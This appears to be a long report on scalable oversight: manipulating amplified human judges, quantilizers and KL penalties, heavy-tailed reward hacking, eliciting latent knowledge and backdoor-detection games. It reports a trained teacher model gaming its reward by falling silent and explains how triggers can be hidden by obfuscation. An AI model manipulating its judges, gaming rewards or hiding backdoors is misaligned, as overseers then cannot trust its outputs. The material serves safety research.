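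He had trouble coming up with a plausible example of a wrong argument like this. He also wasn't sure it would count as a vulnerability, since an argument that passes every inspection seems to be convincing for reasons the judge endorses.

Examples may be easier to find than he suggests. Suppose Hugh believes that people in another country matter less, and a plan harms them for a small benefit at home. Each copy of Hugh checks a step, finds nothing wrong, and approves of how the others checked theirs. The plan passes without any clever trick because every copy shares the belief and none flags it. Splitting the argument into smaller steps won't help.

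Christiano could reply that this plan is what Hugh values, so approving it is not a mistake. That reply doesn't work for factual arguments, because a bridge can fall down even after every copy has approved the proof that it would stand. Debates between two machines before a judge have a related problem, because a long argument can contain a flaw that nobody can find.

### Harmless pieces and a harmful whole

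In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* records that $3,000 of it went to Eric Langlois for an objection to meta-execution.

Langlois argued that the system as a whole is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given suitable instructions. An attacker might therefore write an input that works as a program. Each copy would follow a trivial rule, such as replacing a 1 with a 0 and moving to the next pointer, and see nothing alarming, but together the copies could produce whatever output the attacker wanted. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique that takes over a computer by stringing together fragments of its own legitimate code.

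Hugh's copies don't have to obey instructions they find in a letter, and careful copies would only describe those instructions. But Langlois pointed out that systems often become Turing complete by accident, and suspected that this would be hard to prevent in any system able to answer general questions. Saunders added that copies who see very little may be worse at noticing such an attack, in which case splitting the input could make the group less safe even if it made each copy safer.

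Another critic worried that persuasive messages could spread within HCH. Suppose a copy far down the tree abandons its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the copies above find the argument compelling, they pass it up. In a tree with billions of copies, there could be many such messages, and the ones that reach the top would be those that copies most want to pass on, whether or not they are true. The tree would therefore select for persuasive text even without an attacker.

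### What the judge can no longer do

Some skills depend on seeing the whole input. Wei Dai gave the example of translation, where people who know French and English can use much of what they know only when they translate. Christiano accepted that the translation gets worse if no copy sees the whole sentence, and that after enough rounds of splitting, the group might not know French at all and might recommend consulting a dictionary.

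Breaking inputs into pieces may work better for images. Christiano played a few rounds of a game in which two people argued before a judge about what an image showed. One player might say that it was a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend the claim about the ears by describing two lines that met at a certain angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter on Saunders's essay replied that this works only for differences people can describe. For example, we can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

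Judging value may be more like recognising a face than checking an angle. Someone can tell immediately that Jones's remark was insensitive but struggle to explain why. If breaking the input into pieces removes that ability, the group lacks part of what made Hugh worth consulting.

In Saunders's terms, a low-bandwidth overseer can take in only a small, fixed set of inputs, while a high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as they like. Because a low-bandwidth overseer has a finite number of possible inputs, the builders could write down the answer to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Saunders therefore says that anyone who doubts that a vast collection of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

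With tables, people first have to work out explicit rules of reasoning, including rules for philosophical questions, and the AI learns those rules instead of learning to reason by watching people. With a low-bandwidth judge, the builder therefore has to fill many of the gaps that the operator's judgement was meant to fill.

It is an open question whether such judges can reason about everything when enough of them work together. Christiano called this universality. If the approach worked at all, he thought it had about a 50% chance of resting on a core of simple questions that people understood, and the same chance of resting on a messier core learned from humans.

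The group could also recover lost skills by consulting ordinary people as outside experts. A translator would read the whole French sentence, and the group would treat the translation as evidence. But an attacker could then target the translator, who sees the complete input. Christiano acknowledged that the group would have to reason about human psychology to decide when to trust such people.

A commenter suggested using high-bandwidth judges just once, to design the low-bandwidth system. Another pointed out that a corrupted design might contain the attack and corrupt the people who checked it. Saunders answered that the design job was smaller and might finish before anything went wrong, since a tree of 10^15 copies could be safe even if a tree of 10^20 would almost certainly fail.

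Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. He gave no reason in the note, but the loss of skills like translation is a likely one. In the prize discussion, he wrote that an earlier comment had made him lower his goals for security amplification.

### Splitting tasks among people

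Christiano thought the largest uncertainty was whether people could do useful work this way at all, and that researchers could find out through experiments. Ought ran two relevant studies.

For *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each person inherited the notes and code of those before them. Each puzzle would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total, and solved four.

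On one puzzle, a single wrong line of code remained through a chain of 41 people because nobody could find it in ten minutes. A participant recalled sometimes inheriting ten pages of notes and using the whole turn to read them. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players had little practice and that the study made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The players could also see the whole problem, so the setup was much less restrictive than meta-execution.

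The other study, by Ought (2020), is closer to judging a proposal. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. For each claim, true or false, an expert built a supporting argument from smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

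Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the scoring rule afterwards to give a result like this. Under other reasonable rules, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

One false claim that got through was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have learned that one of them had graduated from college, but the evidence of their age was scattered through it and hard to fit into a short quotation. Splitting had removed the context that would have exposed the error. A judge may also need to see the whole of a manipulative letter, because a single sentence of praise looks harmless unless the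 judge can see that every paragraph has one.

Neither study measured security, because nobody searched for inputs that would mislead the group. Christiano had suggested a direct test. A group tries to make decisions without any member encountering a certain simple idea, while an opponent tries to get that idea to a member.

### The idea in 2026

Work on splitting up human judgement has largely stopped. The latest items on Ought's project page are from September 2022 and describe programs that combine calls to language models, not groups of people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now aims to estimate how a model will behave from the structure it acquires in training. When someone asked on a forum why people no longer discussed security amplification, the only reply was that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well.

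Engineers have meanwhile used the technique to make AI models more capable. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a language model carries out a search procedure one instruction at a time. At each step, it receives only the block of memory that a pointer selects, then writes new blocks and chooses the next pointer. The form is very close to meta-execution, but the purpose is to avoid the errors models make when given too much text at once.

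*Hermes* (2026) limits a model to 8,000 tokens at a time and lets it delegate parts of a mathematical problem to fresh contexts. Capable models do better as they use more computation this way, but smaller open-source models do worse than when they reason in a single context.

These results remove some of the doubt about whether any system can do hard work in pieces. They don't test resistance to attack, though, and the pieces are far larger than Christiano estimated would be safe, with a context of 8,000 tokens, enough to hold all of Hugh's flattering letter.

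## Limiting how hard the machine searches

Meta-execution tries to make the judge harder to fool. Another approach leaves the judge as fallible as before and has the machine search less.

### Siren worlds

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an evil AI that could do harm only by designing possible future worlds for people to inspect. Any world they approved would come about exactly as designed. The AI would design what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides enormous suffering where the inspectors won't find it. An effective siren world might look complicated and slightly frightening at first, then seem to teach the inspectors what goodness really is. Inspectors can't check everything, because their questions and measurements are far simpler than a whole world.

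A search of every possible world for the one that does best on inspection may find a siren world even if there is no evil AI and no one intends harm, because any siren world that is possible is already among the candidates. Armstrong got the idea from Christiano's 2012 definition, whose judge could search all possible worlds.

Good worlds may well outnumber sirens, since a siren needs extra machinery to hide its misery. But Armstrong expected marketing worlds to rank highest. These are optimised entirely to pass inspection, though they may hide nothing terrible. For example, a population of puppets could spend all day telling observers how happy they are, which people in a good world don't do, so the puppets' world would score higher. Extra checks don't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass those as well.

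Armstrong's remedies all weaken the search. People could pick at random among the worlds they would call pretty good, since these should vastly outnumber the sirens. They could inspect only a thousand random worlds, which would probably include no sirens but no good worlds either. Armstrong guessed that finding a good one would require inspecting at least a trillion, and a larger sample is also more likely to contain a siren. Or they could consider only the about 33 million futures that follow from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that searches for whatever inspectors like.

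A critic pointed out that accepting a lower score on inspection doesn't make a random world any better in the ways nobody inspected. The risk depends on how many of the acceptable worlds are bad, which depends on where the candidates come from.

### Drawing from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise rule, called a quantilizer, that makes the source of the candidates explicit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, γ, which might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It sorts these actions by expected score, here the judge's rating V(a), keeps the best-rated fraction q, and draws one at random according to the original weights. With q = 0.1 it draws from the top tenth. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and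 as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that γ includes.

Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer picks a with probability P(a), which is γ(a)/q inside the best fraction and 0 outside it. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is less than γ(a)/q. So for every action

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, because c(a) is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

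Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the machine drew directly from γ.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected rating. A rule that gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q would exceed the bound if all the harm came from that action. Within this limit, the expected rating is highest when the best-rated actions get the full γ(a)/q.

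Suppose bad inputs occur at a rate of 10^−9 under γ, as in the first section's example. Let c be 1 for a bad input and 0 for any other, so that the expected harm is the probability of picking a bad input. The selection pressure is log₂(1/q) bits.

| q | Selection pressure | Bound on the chance of a bad input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 in a billion |
| 10^−4 | 13 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10^−8 | 27 bits | 1 in 10 |
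| 10^−9 | 30 bits | 1, which says nothing |

The last row also describes a real danger. If the judge rates the bad inputs above all others, they make up exactly the best 10^−9 of the distribution, and the machine picks one every time.

The bad inputs in this example are at the very top of the ranking, so the machine could discard that part as well. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* explains that this can be the best choice if the ratings are known to get rapidly worse towards the top. But Taylor's guarantee assumes nothing about where the harm lies, and without such an assumption, discarding the top lowers approval without improving the guarantee.

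### What replaces a definition of a bad input

The proof does not use Q, the real quality of what the judge is rating. It holds for every possible c, including kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, so nobody has to specify which inputs are bad. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) estimates how much information it would take to specify a safe goal for a coding agent. Describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of them. A base distribution makes such a list unnecessary if the people it describes already avoid the disasters.

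The builder instead needs a base distribution in which bad inputs are rare, and the harm from a bad input must be small enough to tolerate at the resulting rate. With q = 10^−4, the chance of a bad input is at most 1 in 100,000. If a bad input wastes £1 million, the expected loss is at most £10 per choice. If it kills eight billion people, the expected loss could be as high as 80,000 deaths per choice.

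Somebody still has to judge that bad inputs are rare under γ. They can judge the source as a whole before any search begins, as with Christiano's list of simple queries. But sampling won't establish a rate as low as 10^−9, because 95% confidence would require about three billion samples without a bad one, and the checkers would have to recognise a bad one when they saw it. History provides some evidence that obvious disasters are rare, since people have written billions of letters and none has ended civilisation.

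The bound gives much less protection against ordinary tricks. If one in a hundred human letters wins approval by flattery, a quantilizer with q = 10^−4 may choose a flattering letter every time. Such a letter is adversarial in this report's sense, even though people already write letters like it.

*Another view of quantilizers* applies the same reasoning to the ratings. Suppose the judge overrates inputs from γ by 0.001 on average. With q = 0.01, the judge can then overrate the machine's choices by at most 0.1 on average, so if their average rating is 0.9, their average quality is at least 0.8. If the guaranteed quality is worse than that of doing nothing, the machine can choose to do nothing.

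### The penalty used in training language models

Companies already use a looser limit of this kind. They start with a base model, π₀, trained to predict text, and then train a new model, π, to earn high scores without moving too far from it. The standard aim is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the score of text y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

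KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability π gives a text to the probability π₀ gives it, averaged over the texts π produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula covers scores based on human preferences and scores from automatic correctness checks.

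*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best π by differentiating the objective while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

so every text keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no text becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before, which gives the same kind of bound as a quantilizer with q = e^(−1/β). For β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and bad inputs at a rate of 10^−9 would appear at most about once in 45,000 choices.

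That protection depends on a fixed β and bounded scores. Engineers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, but the divergence is an average, so a target for it still allows individual texts to become vastly more likely. A quantilizer with q = 10^−4 has a divergence of 9.2 nats from its base. Another policy with the same divergence could pick the bad inputs about 48% of the time, while the quantilizer would pick them at most 0.001% of the time.

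### Scores with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly this can fail when scores are unbounded. The paper treats a score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, so huge values are rare but not negligible, as with returns on shares.

Suppose the base model produces a text scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of scores above a million from 10^−18 to 10^−5, which would add at least 10 to the average score while diverging from the base model by only about 0.0003 nats. By making even higher scores more likely, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence. If quality itself isn't heavy-tailed, average quality ends up no higher than under the base model.

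This proof assumes that the score under the base model is heavy-tailed with a finite average and depends only on the finished text, but it doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. It shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues thought that training would more likely lead to other policies. "Catastrophic" here means that all the optimisation brings no benefit, which is milder than the word's usual meaning.

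They also proved that weakening the penalty can raise average quality without limit if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice.

They also considered picking at random among the outputs that score above a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing with a q that shrinks as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, average quality eventually returns to that of the base model. A very small q can therefore lose the benefit of searching as well as the guarantee.

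The team then measured two openly available reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it couldn't rule out better ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the damage from optimising a flawed measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

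Ratings between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed, so this failure affects learned scores but not the approval function V. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses this fact by replacing the raw score with the estimated probability that a response would beat a reference response. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can do harm where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. If a trading program's rewards are capped, for instance, it is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

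### When the base model only predicts the trusted people

A base model predicts what people would write, and in an unfamiliar situation a good predictor has to assign some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward-seeking machine can exploit this.

Their theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every hypothesis about how the trusted people act, there is another that matches it until some unprecedented event and then predicts near-maximal pursuit of reward. The second hypothesis needs a program only Δ bits longer, and the extra bits mostly describe the reward and the event. Past data can't distinguish the two hypotheses, so the predictor must give the switch a probability of roughly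 2^−Δ. A machine can therefore wait for the event, incur a one-off penalty of about Δ bits, and then pursue reward freely.

More training data barely helps. As the data grows, it includes the simplest events that were previously unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem matters only where near-maximal reward is dangerous, and nobody could build the predictor it describes. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that if very careful, open-minded prediction has this fault, more realistic predictors may develop it as they improve.

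In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and a model trained from it played a teacher. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which another model scored from 0 to 1. The design of the teacher's network limited its total divergence over a conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it used almost none. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the untrained teacher 89% of the time.

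A budget of 10 nats produced a weaker version of the same behaviour. Ten nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even that share of real conversations. The teacher had probably moved further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

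Quantilizers have the same weakness. Their bound holds relative to the predictor, so if the predictor gives a probability of one in a million to something that people never do, the bound uses that probability instead of the true rate of zero.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns it. If one of those hypotheses is true, the predictor never overstates how likely the people are to do something, so limiting how far the machine diverges from the predictor also limits how far it diverges from the people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the machine asks for help. In theory it asks less and less often, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

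### Newer penalties

Much of the later work replaces the KL penalty or makes it unnecessary. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that gives more weight to large increases in probability than KL does. It reports that under an attack on the reward model, a separate measure of quality rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with the Rényi penalties. At the extreme end of this family, the divergence depends only on the largest increase in the probability of any single output, which is the quantity a quantilizer limits.

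Other researchers dropped the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a different constraint on training worked better, especially with weaker reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, which made the penalty unnecessary. Both methods address errors in V̂ but don't correct Hugh's own errors.

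### Giving up the best actions

The cap on P(a) applies to excellent actions as well as terrible ones. If a person would think of a brilliant bridge design once in 10^12 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 10^−4 will produce it at most once in 10^8. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how common good actions are compared with bad ones that win high ratings. If excellent designs turn up once in 10,000 attempts and disastrous ones once in a billion, some values of q will find excellent designs reliably and still keep disasters rare. If excellent designs are rarer than disastrous ones, any q small enough to find them reliably also removes the guarantee against disasters.

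One critic argued that a quantilizer is roughly a maximiser whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, and dismissed it as another way of restricting a machine's output. The equivalence seems about right, but a quantilizer with q = 10^−4 in effect uses its 13 bits to choose among some 10,000 ordinary actions drawn from γ. A maximiser free to write any short text could use its bits to write the most manipulative one.

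Penalties used in practice have a similar drawback. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) says that limits on a model's outputs, including the KL penalty, narrow what training can find and often reduce performance. Cohen and colleagues describe their own proposal as a way to get decently superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best possible performance.

*When to use quantilization* adds that the method is best only when hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not much better. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, maximising or imitating may do better. If both are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. This is a problem for ordinary actions with large, unpredictable consequences. A person's choices might do great harm and great good in equal measure, and a quantilizer could multiply the harm without keeping the good.

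MIRI points out that a quantilizer has one advantage over a rule that accepts any action above a threshold. Building a maximiser would pass almost any threshold, but a quantilizer will seldom build one if the people described by γ seldom do. This is less reassuring if γ describes engineers whose job is to build such systems.

### Many choices, each within the limit

A risk of 1 in 100,000 per choice adds up to nearly 10% over 10,000 independent choices. The problem is worse when the harm comes from a pattern across many choices. Suppose a machine writes Hugh a 500-word letter, drawing each word from the best-rated half of the likely next words. This at most doubles each word's probability, but the whole letter could be 2^500, or about 10^150, times as likely as under γ.

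Taylor illustrated this with a program that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each option a 50% chance. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. By choosing its trades, the trading program could write a dangerous AI without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution.

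If the total harm were the sum of the harms from each choice, quantilizing each choice separately would keep the total within the usual factor of 1/q. The trades don't meet that condition, because each is harmless alone and the harm comes from the combination. The same is true of many letters. The builder could treat the whole sequence as one action, which restores the guarantee for any pattern of harm. But with q = 10^−4, the machine then has only 13 bits of selection to spread over a million trades, so nearly all of them will be what the base distribution would have produced.

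Cohen and colleagues found a related effect with their silent teacher when they lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They advise engineers to watch the total divergence, because a small average per word can conceal a lasting change of behaviour.

A possible compromise is to limit where the machine's choices lead. Vanessa Kosoy adapted quantilization to a machine that moves through a series of states and does harm only through the states it visits. Her version limits how much more often the machine visits any state than the base policy does, and an efficient algorithm can find the best policy within that limit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested penalties on visited states in five environments, including one for glucose control, and found that they consistently worked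 better than penalties on actions.

To use this with Hugh, the builder would have to include his condition in the state description. If the description records only today's letter, a year of letters that slowly win his trust looks like ordinary correspondence.

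## Accepting approval only when it arises for the usual reasons

Builders could try to teach the machine what manipulation is instead of limiting the search. They could collect letters that raised Hugh's approval, have people mark the ones that did so illegitimately, and train the machine to avoid anything similar.

In an online discussion of this idea, one participant pointed out that the machine would probably learn the simplest rule that fits the labels, which is that an influence is legitimate if and only if a human would label it legitimate. That rule is another approval function, so a letter that manipulates Hugh well enough will also be labeled legitimate. More labels from the same people won't help, because the rule fits all of their labels, including the mistaken ones.

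The proposer suggested scoring situations by how familiar they are. Where people understand a situation quickly and fully, the machine would rely on their ratings. In less familiar situations, people sometimes discover after careful thought that a rating was wrong. The machine would learn from those errors and extrapolate to situations so strange that no amount of thought would reveal the error. This avoids the simple rule, because the machine treats some human labels as wrong from the start. But many extrapolations fit the same data. The critic replied that the machine would need good initial assumptions about correct judgements, and that it isn't clear what "correct" means in a case nobody can settle.

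Another suggestion was for the builders to produce misleading inputs themselves and score each one −1. They would know that an input was an attack because they had designed it as one, so they wouldn't need anyone to judge it. That removes the circularity, but the builders would have to be about as good at inventing attacks as the machine.

### The diamond and the cameras

ARC, the research group that Christiano founded, has studied a version of this problem in which the right answer is a physical fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner that picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, because it needs to do so to predict the footage, but the footage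 doesn't show it.

In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose the builders train the model to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using answers from people who watch the cameras. The model could learn to report whether the diamond is there, or whether a person watching the cameras would believe it is. These two rules give different answers only when the camera footage misleads the person, and in those cases the training answers are also wrong.

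In November 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), Christiano proposed a way to avoid depending on the labels. The builders collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. They then look for an explanation, π, of why the model predicts a steady picture of a diamond. The explanation has to refer to the model's internal workings, so "it learned to match reality" is not enough. A suitable one might be that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so the light bouncing off it looks the same from one frame to the next.

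If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but π no longer explains why. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. Normally the atoms stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance left everything looking the same because the robber planned it.

This test depends on whether the model handles an input in the ordinary way, not on whether the input is unusual. A film from an unfamiliar scanner can therefore pass, and a familiar-looking input can fail.

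### Tracing Hugh's approval to its causes

The same test can be applied to a judge by replacing "the diamond appears on camera" with "Hugh approves". Suppose the builders have 10,000 plans that Hugh approved before any machine was trying to win his approval. They also have a model that predicts his ratings, and they find four mechanisms inside it that produce high predictions on these plans:

| Why the model predicts approval | Share of trusted approvals |
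|---|---|
| Hugh sees that the plan saves money | 60% |
| Hugh sees that the plan makes something safer | 30% |
| The plan resembles one that worked before | 9.9% |
| The plan reminds Hugh of his late father | 0.1% |

The builders don't need to know which of these reasons are bad. They assume only that bad reasons account for at most a small share, ε, of the trusted approvals, say 0.2%. They call a set of reasons plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of those approvals, here 99.8%. For each new plan, they find the plausibly good set that explains the least of the predicted approval, and they accept the plan if even that set explains most of it.

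The machine now submits a bridge design with a moving letter about fathers and sons, and the model predicts a rating of 0.97. The first three reasons cover 99.9% of the trusted approvals, so they form a plausibly good set, but they explain almost none of the 0.97, so the builders reject the plan. If the rating had come from saving money, the first reason, the design would have passed, because any set without that reason covers at most 40% of the trusted approvals, too few to be plausibly good. This check doesn't require Hugh to notice how the letter affected him or to approve of the machine's reasons for writing it.

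Real explanations won't divide into separate reasons that add up neatly. Christiano warns that the method depends on which parts of an explanation the test may leave out. If the test could choose the reason "saves money, except on this plan", it could reject anything.

The test also rejects plans approved for good but rare reasons. If Hugh approved 0.1% of the trusted plans because they spared a colony of bats, the test would treat a new plan to spare bats like the letter about fathers. Christiano thinks such false alarms are manageable, for instance by making ε smaller. But ε can't safely be smaller than the true share of bad reasons. If one in a hundred of Hugh's past approvals was due to flattery, ε must be at least 1%, and the test will reject every plan approved for a reason that rare.

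The test also examines the model of Hugh, since nobody can read the mechanisms in his brain. A model that has only learned which words go with high ratings contains nothing that corresponds to grief or thrift, so the test can't distinguish the two.

### Explanations weaker than proofs

Nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights lead to steady pictures of diamonds, so ARC wants a weaker kind of explanation, which it calls a heuristic argument. In such an argument, one typically assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, discussed using heuristic arguments to define an anomaly mathematically in an interview with Filan (2023).

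The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10^−18 for the disaster. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, while estimating the disaster's probability directly would take about 10^18. If someone then shows that two of the events share a cause, the estimate has to go up.

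ARC also wants estimates that never assume unseen behaviour resembles what researchers have already seen. If a program outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, a statistician might infer that it nearly always does. ARC's kind of estimator would count those hundred outputs but wouldn't change its estimate for the other inputs without a structural reason. By this standard, a thousand good decisions by Hugh don't explain why his decisions are good or show which letter would lead him to make a bad one.

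### A game about hidden triggers

A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it misbehave on a secret input, called the trigger, while behaving normally almost everywhere else. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied detecting triggers as a game. They were thinking of an AI that behaves well only during training, but a judge with a hidden weak spot also fits the description.

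The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from an agreed class. A trigger, x*, is then drawn at random from the distribution. Next, the attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*, which must disagree with f at x* but can disagree with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

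The trigger has to be picked at random after the attacker has chosen f. Otherwise the attacker could pick two equally unusual functions, each with its own exception, and the defender could only guess.

When computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on how varied the functions in the class are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

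The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function. Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the function's output on each, and uses these to predict its output on the suspicious input. At most about one batch in five will include an input where f and f* differ, so the defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes the majority prediction. If that prediction differs from the function's actual output, the defender reports a trigger. With enough repetitions, the success rate is provably above 99.8%.

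For Hugh, this would mean learning his taste from his ordinary verdicts and rejecting any verdict that this taste didn't predict. The method would reject his verdict on the letter about fathers, but it would also reject his verdict whenever he rightly changed his mind.

The strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also asked what a fast defender can do. A fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. For general circuits of moderate size, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing, given two cryptographic assumptions. One is that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. An attacker can use such scrambling to hide the special case in the code, and a fast defender can't find it even when given the trigger.

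Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that kind of scrambling, but trained networks are hard to read even without it. A defender who had seen the secret key used to build the program could easily find the trigger. ARC now plans to record structure as it appears during a network's training instead of trying to recover it from the finished network. Builders could do this for a model of Hugh, but not for Hugh himself.

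Decision trees are more encouraging. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at the end of the path, called a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more tests deep. A change that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf, so the defender can count the tests and report long paths. This defence uses only how the tree reached its answer, so the defender doesn't need to know the right answer.

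However, Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas for which a similar check fails. They disagree on only one input, the trigger. In the altered formula, each combination of values that a component can receive occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no component receives anything unusual at the trigger. Rewriting the formula in another way before the check would make the trigger visible.

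The attacker in the game has to make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a maximiser can search for any weak spot Hugh already has. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge a similar difference for the AI they had in mind. They suspect that defences based on relearning may take advantage of this difference, and are more hopeful about defences that inspect the mechanism.

### Does a surprising pattern always have an explanation?

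All of this assumes there are explanations to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center proposed a formal version of this idea in its 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

It concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange the strings of 3n bits so that each output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence is that no string ending in n zeros turns into another string ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) strings to check, and each has about a 2^−n chance of breaking the pattern. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement, the chance that none of them did would be about

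(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, that is around 10^−445. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns all the zeros at the end into ones.

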